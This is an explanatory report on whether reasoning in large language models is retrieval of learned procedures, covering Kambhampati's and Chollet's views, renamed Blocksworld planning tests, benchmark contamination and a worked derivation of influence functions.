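# Whether reasoning in language models is retrieval of learned procedures

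## The question and the terms it needs

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Current models often write out a series of steps before answering a sum, a logic puzzle or a programming task, and the answer is often right. Researchers disagree about where those steps come from. The model may work the problem out, or it may recall a solution or method from its training and fill in the new values. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), a study of the internal states of such models, describes the choice as one between generalizable computation and the retrieval of memorized patterns. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, who takes the sceptical side, calls what models do "approximate retrieval". The dispute bears on what a model can do with a problem that nobody has written about.

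### How a language model learns

Text reaches the model as tokens, which are words or chunks of words. The model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. In the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), an example model given "So long and thanks for" assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the". The program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again, producing essays, proofs and sums one token at a time.

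The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that set the strength of the connections in the network. Modern models have billions to trillions of them, according to Lambert (2026) in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*. Training searches for good parameter values using a measure of error called the loss. At each position in a real text, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the next word is "all" and the model gave it a probability of 0.44, the loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. If the model had given it 0.08, the loss would be about 2.53. Gradient descent then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss, and repeats this over the whole body of text.

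Pretraining is the first and largest round of this training. Most of the text comes from the web, and nobody has to label it, because the text already contains the next word to check each prediction against. Dolma, one openly published collection, holds three trillion tokens. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, more selective set, typically instructions paired with good responses.

In pretraining and fine-tuning, a model imitates steps that somebody or something else wrote, whereas in reinforcement learning it writes its own steps and is rewarded only for the outcome. Training then makes well-rewarded responses more probable. The reward can reflect what human raters prefer or, for mathematics and code, come from an automatic check of the result. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) and most of the field call the second method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.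 The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model R1-Zero this way. According to a later revision of the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), DeepSeek rewarded only correct answers and proper format, and skipped fine-tuning on worked solutions. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that self-checking and reflection seemed to arise during training without anyone having demonstrated them. Researchers dispute whether such training adds methods or only brings out ones that pretraining had already supplied.

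A model's chain of thought is the series of steps it writes before its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) got models to write these steps by putting a few worked examples in the prompt. With eight such examples, Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM reached the best accuracy at the time on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. Reasoning models no longer need the examples because further training, usually by reinforcement learning, makes them write long chains by default.

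The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) illustrates the difference with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, sits up high until it is ground, and stays dry until it is drowned. A system without a chain of thought immediately answers "sugar cube", then justifies it line by line. A reasoning system compares a pencil, coffee beans and a candle with the clues before answering "coffee bean".

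Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that a single pass through the network has a fixed depth, so it struggles with any procedure whose length depends on the input. Written steps help because each one lets the model start another pass from where the last one ended. However, the written steps, or chain of thought, do not necessarily record how the model got its answer. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026), some models answered school mathematics problems correctly even when the experimenters left them no chain of thought.

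### Facts and procedures

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) compare factual questions with reasoning questions in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*. The factual questions include naming the tallest mountain in the world and giving its height, and the reasoning questions include calculating (7 - 4) * 7. A model without access to outside sources can answer the mountain question only if its parameters store the name and height from training. Knowing that Everest is 29,029 feet high doesn't help the model give the height of any other mountain.

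A procedure is a method for solving a kind of problem across many particular values. For example, the formula (y₂ - y₁) / (x₂ - x₁) gives the slope of the line through two points, and a person who knows it can apply it to points they have never seen. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) makes much the same distinction between the content that a model absorbs in pretraining and the abilities it acquires for manipulating that content.

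The line between stored facts and procedures is not sharp. Jurafsky and Martin's examples of what next-word prediction can teach include the fact that Virginia Woolf wrote *A Room of One's Own* and the fact that the square root of 4 is 2. The second is mathematics, but a model could store it in the same way as the first. It could also store 3 * 7 = 21, which most adults remember rather than work out. Long multiplication uses such remembered products at every step, so a single correct answer can depend on both a procedure and many stored facts.

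### Four accounts of a correct answer

The literature has no agreed terms for the ways a model might reach a correct answer. The four labels below are this report's own.

- Answer recall: the answer, or the steps with those very values, stood in the training data, and the model reproduces it.
- Procedure reuse: the model learned a procedure in training and applies it to values it had not seen with that procedure.
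- Procedure composition: the model joins procedures or steps that it learned separately, in a sequence that the training data did not contain.
- Procedure construction: the model works out a procedure that was neither in the training data nor a routine combination of what was there.

Ruis and colleagues studied two models, the smaller of which has 7 billion parameters. For the bracket sum, this smaller model first calculated the bracket, 7 - 4 = 3, then multiplied, 3 * 7 = 21, and answered 21.

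This could be recall. The numbers are small and school exercises are common on the web, so some page may well contain this exact sum and its solution. The two lines might also come from different pages. Ruis and colleagues describe this possibility as remembering the answers to the steps and patching them together. When they searched the training data, they counted 7 - 4 = 3 in one document and 3 * 7 = 21 in another as a full answer. This standard is generous to the retrieval view, because the model must still put the steps in order. The definition of answer recall above uses the same standard.

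It could be reuse, where the model has learned a rule for working out the bracket first and then multiplying, and has put 7, 4 and 7 into it. It could also be composition, where the model has learned subtraction from one body of text and multiplication from another, each as a procedure that works for any numbers, and has combined them here because the notation required both. Sums with brackets are so common that a new combination is the least likely of the three explanations for this example, but the output can't rule it out, because the model would write the same lines and arrive at 21 in all three cases.

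Changing the question helps a little to distinguish working a problem out from recalling its solution. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* describes the usual pair of tests. A small edit that alters the meaning should change the answer of a model that works the problem out, whereas a model that has memorized the solution may repeat the old answer. A paraphrase that keeps the meaning should not affect the first model's answer but may cause the second to fail. If a model still gave 21 for (7 - 5) * 7, we would suspect recall. Larger numbers also test for recall. Hardly any document will contain (8317 - 4692) * 7, so a correct answer of 25,375 is strong evidence against recall of the whole sum, though it does not distinguish reuse from composition. A wrong answer would not show that the model had merely remembered the small sum, because longer numbers create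 more opportunities for error.

No version of this sum could provide evidence of construction, because school algebra books teach the rule for brackets and a model trained on the web already has the method it needs. A test of construction needs a problem that known methods can't solve, and reasonable assurance that the missing method was not in the training data. It also needs a judgement about which combinations of known methods are routine, and experts can disagree about that even when they agree on every line of a solution.

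### What the model might be retrieving

Whether retrieval excludes reasoning depends on what the model retrieves. If it retrieves the answer, nothing remains to be worked out. If it retrieves a worked example, it still has to match the numbers in the old problem to those in the new one and redo the arithmetic. If it retrieves a general method, it has to recognise that the method applies and then carry it out. A student who remembers the quadratic formula and uses it to solve an unfamiliar equation has retrieved something, but few teachers would say that the student had not reasoned.

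Engineers have built systems that combine retrieving a method with reasoning through a problem. *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (2026) describes a way to extract procedures from existing solutions, store them, and supply relevant ones to a reasoning model while it works. Several openly available models improved on mathematics, science and coding tasks with this approach. It explicitly retrieves procedures from an outside store rather than from the model's parameters, but the results show that retrieval and reasoning can support each other.

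Definitions of reasoning differ. Nwadike and colleagues define it as a kind of search in which both the next step and the stopping point depend on what earlier steps found. They distinguish it from memorization, which is near-exact reproduction, and from comprehension, their term for completing familiar patterns. They compare two imagined models, one that has seen three school word problems and another that has seen 10,000. The fourth problem may require reasoning from the first model, while the 10,001st may be pattern completion for the second. On this definition, a good deal of procedure reuse would not be reasoning. Someone with a looser definition could accept the same facts and still call it reasoning, so part of the disagreement is about the word and can't be settled by experiment.

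### Why held-out tests no longer settle the matter

Machine learning researchers used to guard against memorization by setting some problems aside, training the model on the rest, and testing it on the ones it had not seen. This no longer works when the training data runs to trillions of tokens, because that text comes from the web, where public test questions also appear. Developers of leading models seldom disclose what they trained on, so outsiders cannot check for overlap. Developers can filter their data for copies of test questions, but a filter that looks for matching strings misses reworded questions.

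Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the public training data of the model Olmo 3 for items with the same content as a test question in different wording. The search covered all of the fine-tuning data and a 1% sample of the pretraining data. They found at least one such duplicate for 76% of the problems in a test set from CodeForces, a competitive programming site, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. The researchers used a language model to identify duplicates, and when they checked its judgments by hand, it had missed duplicates more often than it had wrongly flagged them, so the true number of duplicates is probably higher.

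The same researchers then fine-tuned Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the problems in MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles in story form. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both that half and the half they had held back. Recall of answers cannot explain the gain on the held-back half. Yet performance on a related test of detective puzzles stayed flat, which suggests that the model had learned how to do MuSR problems and not how to reason about mysteries in general. The evidence for this is weak, since Olmo 3 scored near chance on the detective puzzles before fine-tuning. Spiesberger and colleagues call this pattern shallow generalization. In the terms used here, it looks like the reuse of procedures that fit one test and little else.

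Even a perfect filter would leave the problem of deciding what to remove. Spiesberger and colleagues count a training item as a duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. By that standard, a page that teaches brackets using other numbers comes close to duplicating (7 - 4) * 7, but a sensible developer would keep it because models learn arithmetic from such pages. Removing answers from the training data guards against answer recall. If developers also removed every method, the test would measure procedure construction, but the model would have very little to build a procedure from.

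### What the different kinds of evidence can show

Because held-out tests are compromised, researchers have turned to other evidence. One approach traces an output back to the training documents that made it more likely. This is the most direct check on recall, because researchers can look for the answer in those documents. Ruis and colleagues used it and concluded that reasoning in their two models was unlike retrieval, though they claim only "evidence, and not proof". The influence scores are estimates that cover a sample of the training data, and they do not show how the network uses what it learned from a document.

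Studies of the network's internals can identify the computation that turns 7, 4 and 7 into 21 on a given prompt, but they do not show whether the model learned it from one textbook or from thousands of scattered pages.

Success on unfamiliar inputs can rule out recall. Failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the procedure, make a mistake in carrying it out, or fail to apply it because of how the problem is worded. As *Beyond Fixed Directions* notes, behavioural results alone do not establish how a model represents anything internally. Tests of composition also require knowing that the combination was absent from training, and experimenters can be confident of that only if they built the training data themselves or searched it thoroughly.

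Comparing a model before and after reinforcement learning can show whether it now solves problems that it previously failed no matter how many attempts it had, but not that the ingredients of the new solutions were new.

Problems without a known solution come closest to a test of construction. If a problem was truly open and the model's solution holds up when checked, the model did not copy the answer. It may still have used methods that specialists have used for decades, and only specialists can tell whether it did.

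Research on human experts affects the standard for what counts as reasoning, though it provides no evidence about what happens inside a network. If chess masters and experienced physicists also work largely from stored patterns, then a model's dependence on stored procedures does not by itself show that it isn't reasoning.

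## The claim that language models retrieve instead of reasoning

Kambhampati, of Arizona State University, tested his claim on planning and set out the argument in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024). A planning problem specifies a starting state, a goal and a list of possible actions. A solution is a sequence of those actions that leads from the start to the goal. A program can check a proposed plan step by step, so nobody has to judge whether it sounds sensible.

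### Kambhampati's argument

The argument starts from what Kambhampati calls approximate retrieval. Unlike a database, which returns a stored record exactly, a model builds a completion token by token, and the result may resemble many training texts without matching any of them. On his account, this mixing of remembered material lets models write sentences nobody has written before and also makes them state falsehoods fluently.

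Kambhampati also argues that principled reasoning often needs search. A planner has to work out where different sequences of actions would lead and discard the ones that fail, and the number of sequences grows very quickly with their length. He sees nothing in the training or operation of language models to suggest that they search in this way. This is the weakest step in the argument, because training rewards accurate predictions however the network makes them, and the best way to predict the last line of a worked solution might be to compute it.

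Correct answers don't show whether a model is reasoning, because memorising enough questions and answers can look like reasoning. Kambhampati gives the example of the interview question about why manhole covers are round. Interviewers may have learned something about the first candidates they asked, but now they mostly learn who has practised interview questions. A model trained on the web has been trained on far more questions and answers than any candidate has practised.

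Kambhampati applies the same reasoning to fine-tuning. A model trained on many solved planning problems may make better guesses, but in his view the training has only turned planning into a memory task. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on 1,000 solved problems. The fine-tuned model solved 122 of 600 new problems, while the original had solved 6 with one example in its prompt. The researchers considered this a limited gain. By his own argument, Kambhampati would have to class even a perfect score as retrieval, which makes this part of his view hard to test. It is more useful to ask whether the stored material works on problems unlike those in the fine-tuning set.

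### The renamed Blocksworld test

Blocksworld is a standard exercise in planning research. Blocks stand on a table or on one another, and a hand that holds one block at a time must stack them in a particular order. The hand can pick up a block only if the hand is empty, the block is on the table and nothing is on top of it.

Valmeekam and colleagues gave models the rules in the prompt and then changed the vocabulary. "Pickup" became "attack", "unstack" became "feast", and the term for an empty hand became "harmony". The logic stayed the same, so a correct plan for the original problem, translated word for word, would also solve the renamed one. A second version used random strings as names. Classical planners, programs that search for a plan using only the formal rules, perform equally well whatever the names.

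GPT-4 solved 210 of 600 ordinary problems, one of the problems with misleading names and none of those with random strings. Adding one worked example to the prompt raised the scores to 26 with misleading names and 12 with random strings. An example that also tracked the state of the blocks after each action raised the score with misleading names to 54, or 9%. Valmeekam and colleagues also had an automatic checker point out GPT-4's errors over as many as 15 rounds, which helped it correct 41 of 50 failed ordinary problems but only 5 of 50 renamed ones. They concluded that GPT-4's successes on ordinary problems probably came from pattern matching, since reasoning should still work when the names change.

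*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) tested whether GPT-4 did badly on the renamed problem only because it did not recognize it as Blocksworld. The prompt included the translation back into ordinary terms, but GPT-4 still scored only 10%. It would have scored about 35% if it had translated reliably and then planned as well as it did on ordinary Blocksworld, so it was failing to combine translation and planning, which it could do separately.

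### Later results

The same 2024 paper tested o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems, 52.8% of those with misleading names and 37.3% of those with random strings. The random-string version also replaced English sentences with formal planning notation, so the last drop may not be due to the names alone. The classical planner Fast Downward solved every problem, taking about a quarter of a second on each.

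The model did worse outside this test set. It solved under 24% of 110 larger problems that used ordinary names and needed at least 20 steps each. It also wrote a full plan for 54 of 100 problems whose goals were impossible.

In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) set a much harder test, which they have since extended to newer models. They generated 360 new tasks in eight domains, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. The models could not use outside tools. In the renamed version of the tasks, random strings replaced the names of all actions, objects and properties.

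| System | Solved with ordinary names (of 360) | Solved with random strings (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |

Every model that could solve the ordinary tasks solves fewer after renaming. Gemini 3.1 Pro, however, loses less than 6% of its solved tasks and nearly matches a competition-winning planner that had 30 minutes per task.

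Gemini's high score does not appear to come from recognising the disguised domains. In its written reasoning, Gemini regularly identifies four of the eight domains, including Blocksworld, from their structure alone, but it never identifies the other four. If recognition explained the score, the disguise should reduce performance much more in the domains that Gemini doesn't recognise. The number of solved tasks instead falls by seven in each group, from 104 to 97 in the recognised domains and from 141 to 134 in the others.

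### How Kambhampati's position changed

Kambhampati's group revised its description of language models when o1 appeared. In the 2024 evaluation, the group called earlier models approximate retrievers and said that OpenAI seems to have trained o1 to be an approximate reasoner. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), a fuller evaluation of o1, also says the model has abilities resembling slow, deliberate thought.

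Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam (2025) are more guarded. In *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?*, they discuss reinforcement learning in which an automatic checker determines which of the model's attempts are rewarded. After many rounds, the model can often produce on its first attempt what the checker once had to pick out from its attempts. They describe this as "iteratively compiling reasoning into retrieval", and say it is still undecided whether the resulting models have moved beyond approximate retrieval.

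On this account, training involves generating and testing, but the model may have stored either solutions to particular problems or a procedure for solving that kind of problem. The example given is multiplication, where a model trained on numbers of one length soon gets worse as the numbers grow longer. A model that had fully learned the procedure would also multiply longer numbers correctly, apart from slips.

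The group also disputes that the chain of thought is evidence of reasoning. In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati and his colleagues draw on experiments, reported in *Beyond Semantics*, with small models trained to find paths through mazes. The training data included the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm, so the researchers could check whether a model's steps were valid. Models often wrote invalid steps but still reached correct solutions. The researchers then trained other models on mazes paired with steps from different mazes. These models performed about as well as those trained on correct steps, and sometimes better.

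This is good evidence that intermediate text can be useful without describing a valid argument. It is weaker evidence about large reasoning models, which learn from far more varied text, and it doesn't show what computation produces the answer. But it weakens one part of Corrêa and colleagues' case, because they judged whether Gemini recognised a domain by reading its written steps, and the model may have used familiar structure without naming it.

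In *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026), Kambhampati says his working hypothesis is still that language models do approximate retrieval. He now places approximate retrieval between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. He compares the steps a model writes to mumbling to jog one's memory, where the words matter less than what they bring to mind. In the same article, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI says the company's model reasons as a human would.

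### Chollet's store of programs

François Chollet, who created the Keras programming library and the ARC reasoning puzzles, also describes a language model as a store, but one that holds programs. In his 2023 essay *How I think about LLM prompt engineering*, he compares a model to a database of millions of small programs absorbed from human text. A program here is an operation that the network can apply to an input. If a user asks the model to rewrite a poem in the style of Shakespeare, part of the prompt selects a rewriting program, and the poem and the name "Shakespeare" are its inputs. The programs lie in a continuous space, so a prompt can also retrieve a blend of several.

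Kambhampati's claim is mostly about completions and past cases. He accepts that models can also supply general planning knowledge, such as which actions are available and what they do. But he denies that models can assemble this knowledge into a plan that works when the steps interfere with one another.

Stored completions would be little help with the earlier calculation, (8317 - 4692) * 7, but a model that stores programs would need only those for subtraction and multiplication. On Chollet's account, models routinely reuse procedures and may also be able to compose them to some extent through blending. This already counts as reasoning under the looser definition.

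Chollet, too, changed his assessment when reasoning models appeared. Writing for the ARC Prize about OpenAI's o3 in December 2024, he said that earlier models could fetch and run stored programs but could not recombine them into a new program for a new task. He thought o3 could recombine them, probably by searching over possible chains of thought.

### What would count against each view

If a model solves new problems whose solutions are too long and whose vocabulary is too strange to come from stored text, that is evidence against the retrieval of completions. Corrêa and colleagues' results come close to this. The models they tested produced valid plans of more than 200 steps for newly generated tasks, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did nearly as well when the names in the tasks were random. Approximate retrieval can explain these results only if "retrieval" includes fetching a general method and applying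 it correctly hundreds of times, and that account is hard to distinguish from Chollet's view.

The same results are compatible with a store of programs. Models did especially well in domains where a plan repeats the same pattern of actions. In Blocksworld, Gemini often used the well-known strategy of putting every block on the table and then building the required stacks from scratch. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports a result that stored programs explain less easily. Gemini 3.0 Pro found close to the shortest plans for Blocksworld and for a disguised version written as a graph puzzle, whereas putting every block on the table first can waste many moves. The paper attributes this to genuine reasoning about the structure of the problem, although a better stored strategy could also contribute.

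It would count against Chollet's view if models could apply a procedure only to the values they had seen in training. Other tests with altered inputs examine this possibility. His view would also fail if a model solved a problem that no stored program, or blend of programs, could solve. This is much harder to show, because nobody has a list of the stored programs and there is no agreed limit on what counts as a blend.

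GPT-4's failure on renamed problems is consistent with both views. If the model was matching remembered cases, the new words removed the match. If it had a stored planning program, the words "attack" and "feast" may have failed to select it, or selected something else. The test does show that GPT-4 was not using a general planner that works regardless of names. *The rise of reasoning machines*, in the newsletter Interconnects, argues in response to a different critical paper that individual failures cannot prove that models are unable to reason. Hundreds of failures on one kind of change are more informative, but they can't show that the model would fail on every other kind of problem.

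Replacing names gradually better shows how much a model depends on familiar words. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) did this with 40 small Blocksworld problems and Qwen 2.5-72B, an older model without reasoning training. It solved 27 with ordinary names, 19 when half the names were meaningless and 16 when all were. The sample is too small to say much about each stage, but the model still solved more than half as many problems without any familiar action or property names. The additional failures came from badly formed actions and from actions that the rules didn't allow at that point. A model can therefore still carry out a procedure when the words are unfamiliar, though less reliably.

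People might also do worse on the renamed test. Valmeekam and colleagues gave 50 people one Blocksworld problem each, and 39 solved it, but all the problems used the ordinary names. In Peter Wason's card puzzle, people must decide which cards to turn over to check whether a rule holds. They usually do badly when the rule concerns letters and numbers, and much better when it concerns the legal drinking age. Few psychologists would conclude from this that people cannot reason.

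A person with enough time and a pencil could write down what each strange word permits and work through the renamed problem slowly. Reasoning models also take longer on renamed problems. On average, o1-preview spent 40 seconds on an ordinary problem and 83 seconds on one with misleading names, and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote substantially more reasoning tokens when the names were random. A fair comparison between people and models would give people the renamed rules and time to work with them, and would record their errors as well as their final scores.

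## How influence functions trace an answer to training documents

Renaming tests do not show which training text a model learned its method from. The ideal way to find out would be to remove one document from the training data, retrain the model from scratch, and compare the two models. If the new model gave the worked answer to (7 - 4) * 7 a much lower probability, the document had contributed to that answer.

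Nobody can measure every document's effect on a large language model by retraining, because each document would need its own training run. Ruis and colleagues examined 5 million documents for each of their two models, so they would have had to pretrain each model 5 million times. Influence functions estimate these effects from the trained model, without retraining it. Frank Hampel introduced the method in statistics in 1974, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought it to deep learning in 2017. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) scaled it up to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest models previously studied this way had 300 million.

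### From removing a document to reweighting it

In training, each document normally counts equally towards the average loss. The method gives one document slightly more or less weight and calculates how the best parameters would respond. Write L(x, θ) for the loss on document x when the parameters are θ, and J(θ) for the average loss over all N training documents. If document x gets extra weight ε, training minimises

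J(θ) + ε L(x, θ).

θ(ε) denotes the parameters that minimise this sum, and θ₀ denotes the original parameters, with no extra weight. Setting ε to −1/N cancels the document's share of the average, which is equivalent to removing the document, and setting it to +1/N is equivalent to adding a second copy.

At a minimum, the loss has no slope in any direction. The gradient, written ∇, is the list of slopes, one for each parameter, so

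∇J(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(x, θ(ε)) = 0.

Differentiating this with respect to ε, and then setting ε to zero, gives

H (dθ/dε) + ∇L(x, θ₀) = 0, and therefore dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ₀).

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss J at θ₀. It measures how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the parameters change, and H⁻¹ is its inverse.

A shift in billions of parameters means little by itself. The last step converts it into a change in some quantity f that depends on the parameters, such as the log-probability of the completion that a researcher wants to trace. By the chain rule,

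influence of x on f = −∇f(θ₀)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ₀).

The raised T means the two lists on either side of H⁻¹ combine into a single number, and multiplying that number by ε gives the predicted change in f. When f is a log-probability, a positive influence means more weight on the document would make the completion more likely, and removing the document would make it less likely. Some papers use the loss on the completion as f, or describe the effect of removal, so their formulas can differ from this one by a minus sign.

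The inverse Hessian corrects for how tightly the rest of the training data constrains each parameter. Suppose a document's gradient has magnitude 1 for each of two independent parameters, and the average loss has a curvature of 10 along the first and 0.1 along the second. Per unit of ε, the first parameter moves by 0.1 and the second by 10. Comparing gradients without this correction would treat the two movements as equal. The inverse also accounts for parameters that can compensate for each other.

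### A worked example with three numbers

Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, and three training examples, the numbers 1, 2 and 6. Its loss on a number x is L = (θ − x)² / 2. The mean of the examples minimises the average loss, so θ₀ = 3.

To estimate the effect of removing the 6, we first compute the gradient of its loss, θ − x = 3 − 6 = −3. The second derivative of the average loss is 1, so H and H⁻¹ are both 1. The influence of the 6 on θ is therefore −1 × (−3) = 3. Removing the 6 corresponds to ε = −1/3, so the predicted change in the mean is 3 × (−1/3) = −1, and the predicted new mean is 2. The actual mean of the remaining numbers, 1 and 2, is 1.5.

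The exact solution for any weight ε is θ(ε) = (3 + 6ε) / (1 + ε), and the influence function follows the tangent to this curve at ε = 0. The estimate has the right direction but treats the curvature of the loss as fixed at 1. The 6 supplies a third of that curvature, so removing it leaves only 2/3, and the mean falls by 1.5 instead of the estimated 1. The tangent also treats adding and removing a 6 as exact opposites, so it predicts that a second 6 would raise the mean to 4, when the true figure is 3.75.

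For a mean of N numbers, the true effect of removing one is N / (N − 1) times the estimate. The error is 50% of the estimate with three numbers and negligible with a million. A language model is trained on far more than a million documents, but its loss doesn't have the simple bowl shape of this example, so a large N doesn't guarantee a good estimate.

### Models that have not finished training

The derivation assumes that training has reached a single lowest point, where the loss curves upwards in every direction. But developers usually stop training a language model before it converges, and many different parameter values may fit the data equally well. The Hessian can then have zero curvature in some directions, which would make the calculation divide by zero, or negative curvature. *Steering by Influence* (2026) notes that the formula is undefined under these conditions. According to the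 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the original form of influence functions performs poorly in practice.

*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) responded by changing the target of the estimate. Its proximal Bregman response function starts from the model's parameters at the end of training and adjusts them to fit the chosen document a little better or worse, with penalties for changing the model's outputs on the training data and for moving the parameters far. With the squared loss of the worked example, the output penalty is half the squared change in the output. For other losses, a measure called a Bregman divergence replaces it.

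The resulting formula replaces the Hessian H with G + λI. G is the Gauss-Newton matrix, which approximates the Hessian but never has negative curvature. The damping term λI adds a small positive amount to the curvature in every direction, so the inverse always exists.

This gives the calculation a precise but different meaning. The new formula describes a small adjustment to the finished model, whereas the original experiment concerned a whole training run without the document. Grosse and colleagues tested their estimates against the results of this adjustment but did not examine how well those results reflect training. They expect the adjustment to miss events such as the formation of complex circuits, which are groups of connections that carry out a computation together.

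A page could therefore help a procedure form early in training but have almost no influence on the finished model. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2026) give some reason to take this possibility seriously in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*. They found that influence changes during training, both in a toy model and in language models. Their theory predicts sharp peaks and even changes of sign.

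Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-free Data Attribution*, avoid the inverse Hessian by averaging over a probability distribution of parameters instead of using the single set of trained parameters. They list a model size of about 3 billion parameters and a scale of 50 million tokens among the method's limitations.

### The approximations used for language models

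Even when the Hessian's inverse exists, it is far too large to compute. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the Hessian has about 49 billion billion entries, so researchers simplify it in several ways.

Gradient similarity, which needs the least compute of these methods, leaves out the curvature correction. It scores a document highly if the document's gradient points in a similar direction to the gradient of the query (the prompt and completion under study). TrackStar estimates a correction from the gradients. It compresses the gradients of documents and queries, measures which directions are common among them, and gives those directions less weight so they don't dominate every comparison.

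K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) approximates the Hessian more closely. It treats the layers as independent, and it assumes that each layer's inputs are independent of the gradients at its outputs. It can then build a layer's curvature from two tables, one describing the inputs and the other describing the gradients. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this reduces a trillion entries to 2 million. EK-FAC, which Grosse and colleagues and Ruis and colleagues used, also adjusts the estimated curvature along each direction.

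EK-FAC is not properly defined for attention layers, the parts of the network that move information between tokens. Both groups therefore calculated influence only through the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. This omission matters for studying reasoning, since Ruis and colleagues cite earlier evidence that some forms of reasoning take place in attention layers.

The calculation also limits how many documents researchers can score, since ranking all the pretraining data for a single query would take about as much computation as pretraining. Ruis and colleagues drew six examples from each batch of training data, which gave them 5 million documents of 512 tokens each, or about 2.5 billion tokens. They processed the queries together so they had to pass over the sample only once. They had no scores for documents outside the sample, some of which may have been decisive.

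They also had to compare short factual answers with longer chains of thought, so they divided each score by the information in the completion. They measured this information in nats, as the sum of the model's losses on the completion's tokens. Dividing by it gives a document's contribution per nat, so a completion doesn't score higher merely because it contains more information.

These scores rely on two more simplifications. The models that wrote the answers had been fine-tuned, but the calculation covers only the influence of pretraining documents. Ruis and colleagues also compressed the query gradients to fit them all in memory. On a small model, scores computed with this compression and a further simplification of the curvature still had a correlation of 0.93 with scores from a fuller calculation.

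### Testing the estimates by retraining

Researchers can retrain small models or repeat the fine-tuning of larger ones. Ruis and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 8,000 examples from DROP, a reading test that also requires skills such as subtraction and counting. They then removed some of the examples and repeated the fine-tuning five times. Accuracy averaged 57% when they removed 2,000 examples at random, 43% when they chose the examples by gradient similarity, and 38% when they chose them by EK-FAC. With 1,000 examples removed, gradient similarity and EK-FAC did equally well.

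*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) also found that removing high-scoring fine-tuning examples changed a model's behaviour after retraining. These experiments show that the scores can identify influential data, but the experiments cover only fine-tuning, where a few thousand examples have a much larger effect than they would among trillions of pretraining tokens.

A document may also score highly for a reason other than the one a researcher has in mind. Kowal and colleagues argue that tracing a single query favours documents that share the query's wording. For example, a page might score highly for the bracket sum because it contains the phrase "think step by step", not because it teaches arithmetic.

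Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested this for pretraining. They trained GPT-2-type models on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. For each grammatical pattern or group of facts, they trained one model on all the text and another on the text without the relevant sentences. They kept only the test items that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, because the removed sentences had probably made the difference on those items. Then they checked whether they could find those sentences using influence scores for the full model.

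Each test item paired a correct sentence with an incorrect one, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". The researchers ranked training sentences by how much more they influenced the correct version, and counted how many of the top ten contained the target pattern. For the largest model, the best method found the pattern in 86% of the top ten for sentences such as "There are few cars", where only certain words of quantity can follow "there are", but in only 30% for "himself" and "herself". For facts, a training sentence counted only if it named both entities, such as Paris and France, and at most 35% of the top ten did.

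An ordinary keyword search filled the top ten for "himself" and "herself" with correct hits every time, so a lack of suitable sentences doesn't explain the 30%. But many of the high-scoring sentences without the target pattern were still related to the grammar, so they weren't necessarily mistakes. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn to match "boy" with "himself".

Facts were more of a problem. In the model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten sentences under K-FAC named only one of the two entities, and 19% named both. Some of the sentences naming one entity could have had a real effect, since sentences about Paris alone may make "Paris" a more likely answer in general. Others probably scored highly because the researchers scaled the gradients in a way that favoured very short texts, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Ruis and colleagues applied a similar scaling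 before they searched for answers, but their documents were all the same length, so this bias should be smaller.

K-FAC was the most consistent of the three methods that Sindlinger and colleagues compared, and gradient similarity was the weakest. Their results support using influence scores to find broad patterns across many queries more than to draw conclusions about any one highly ranked document.

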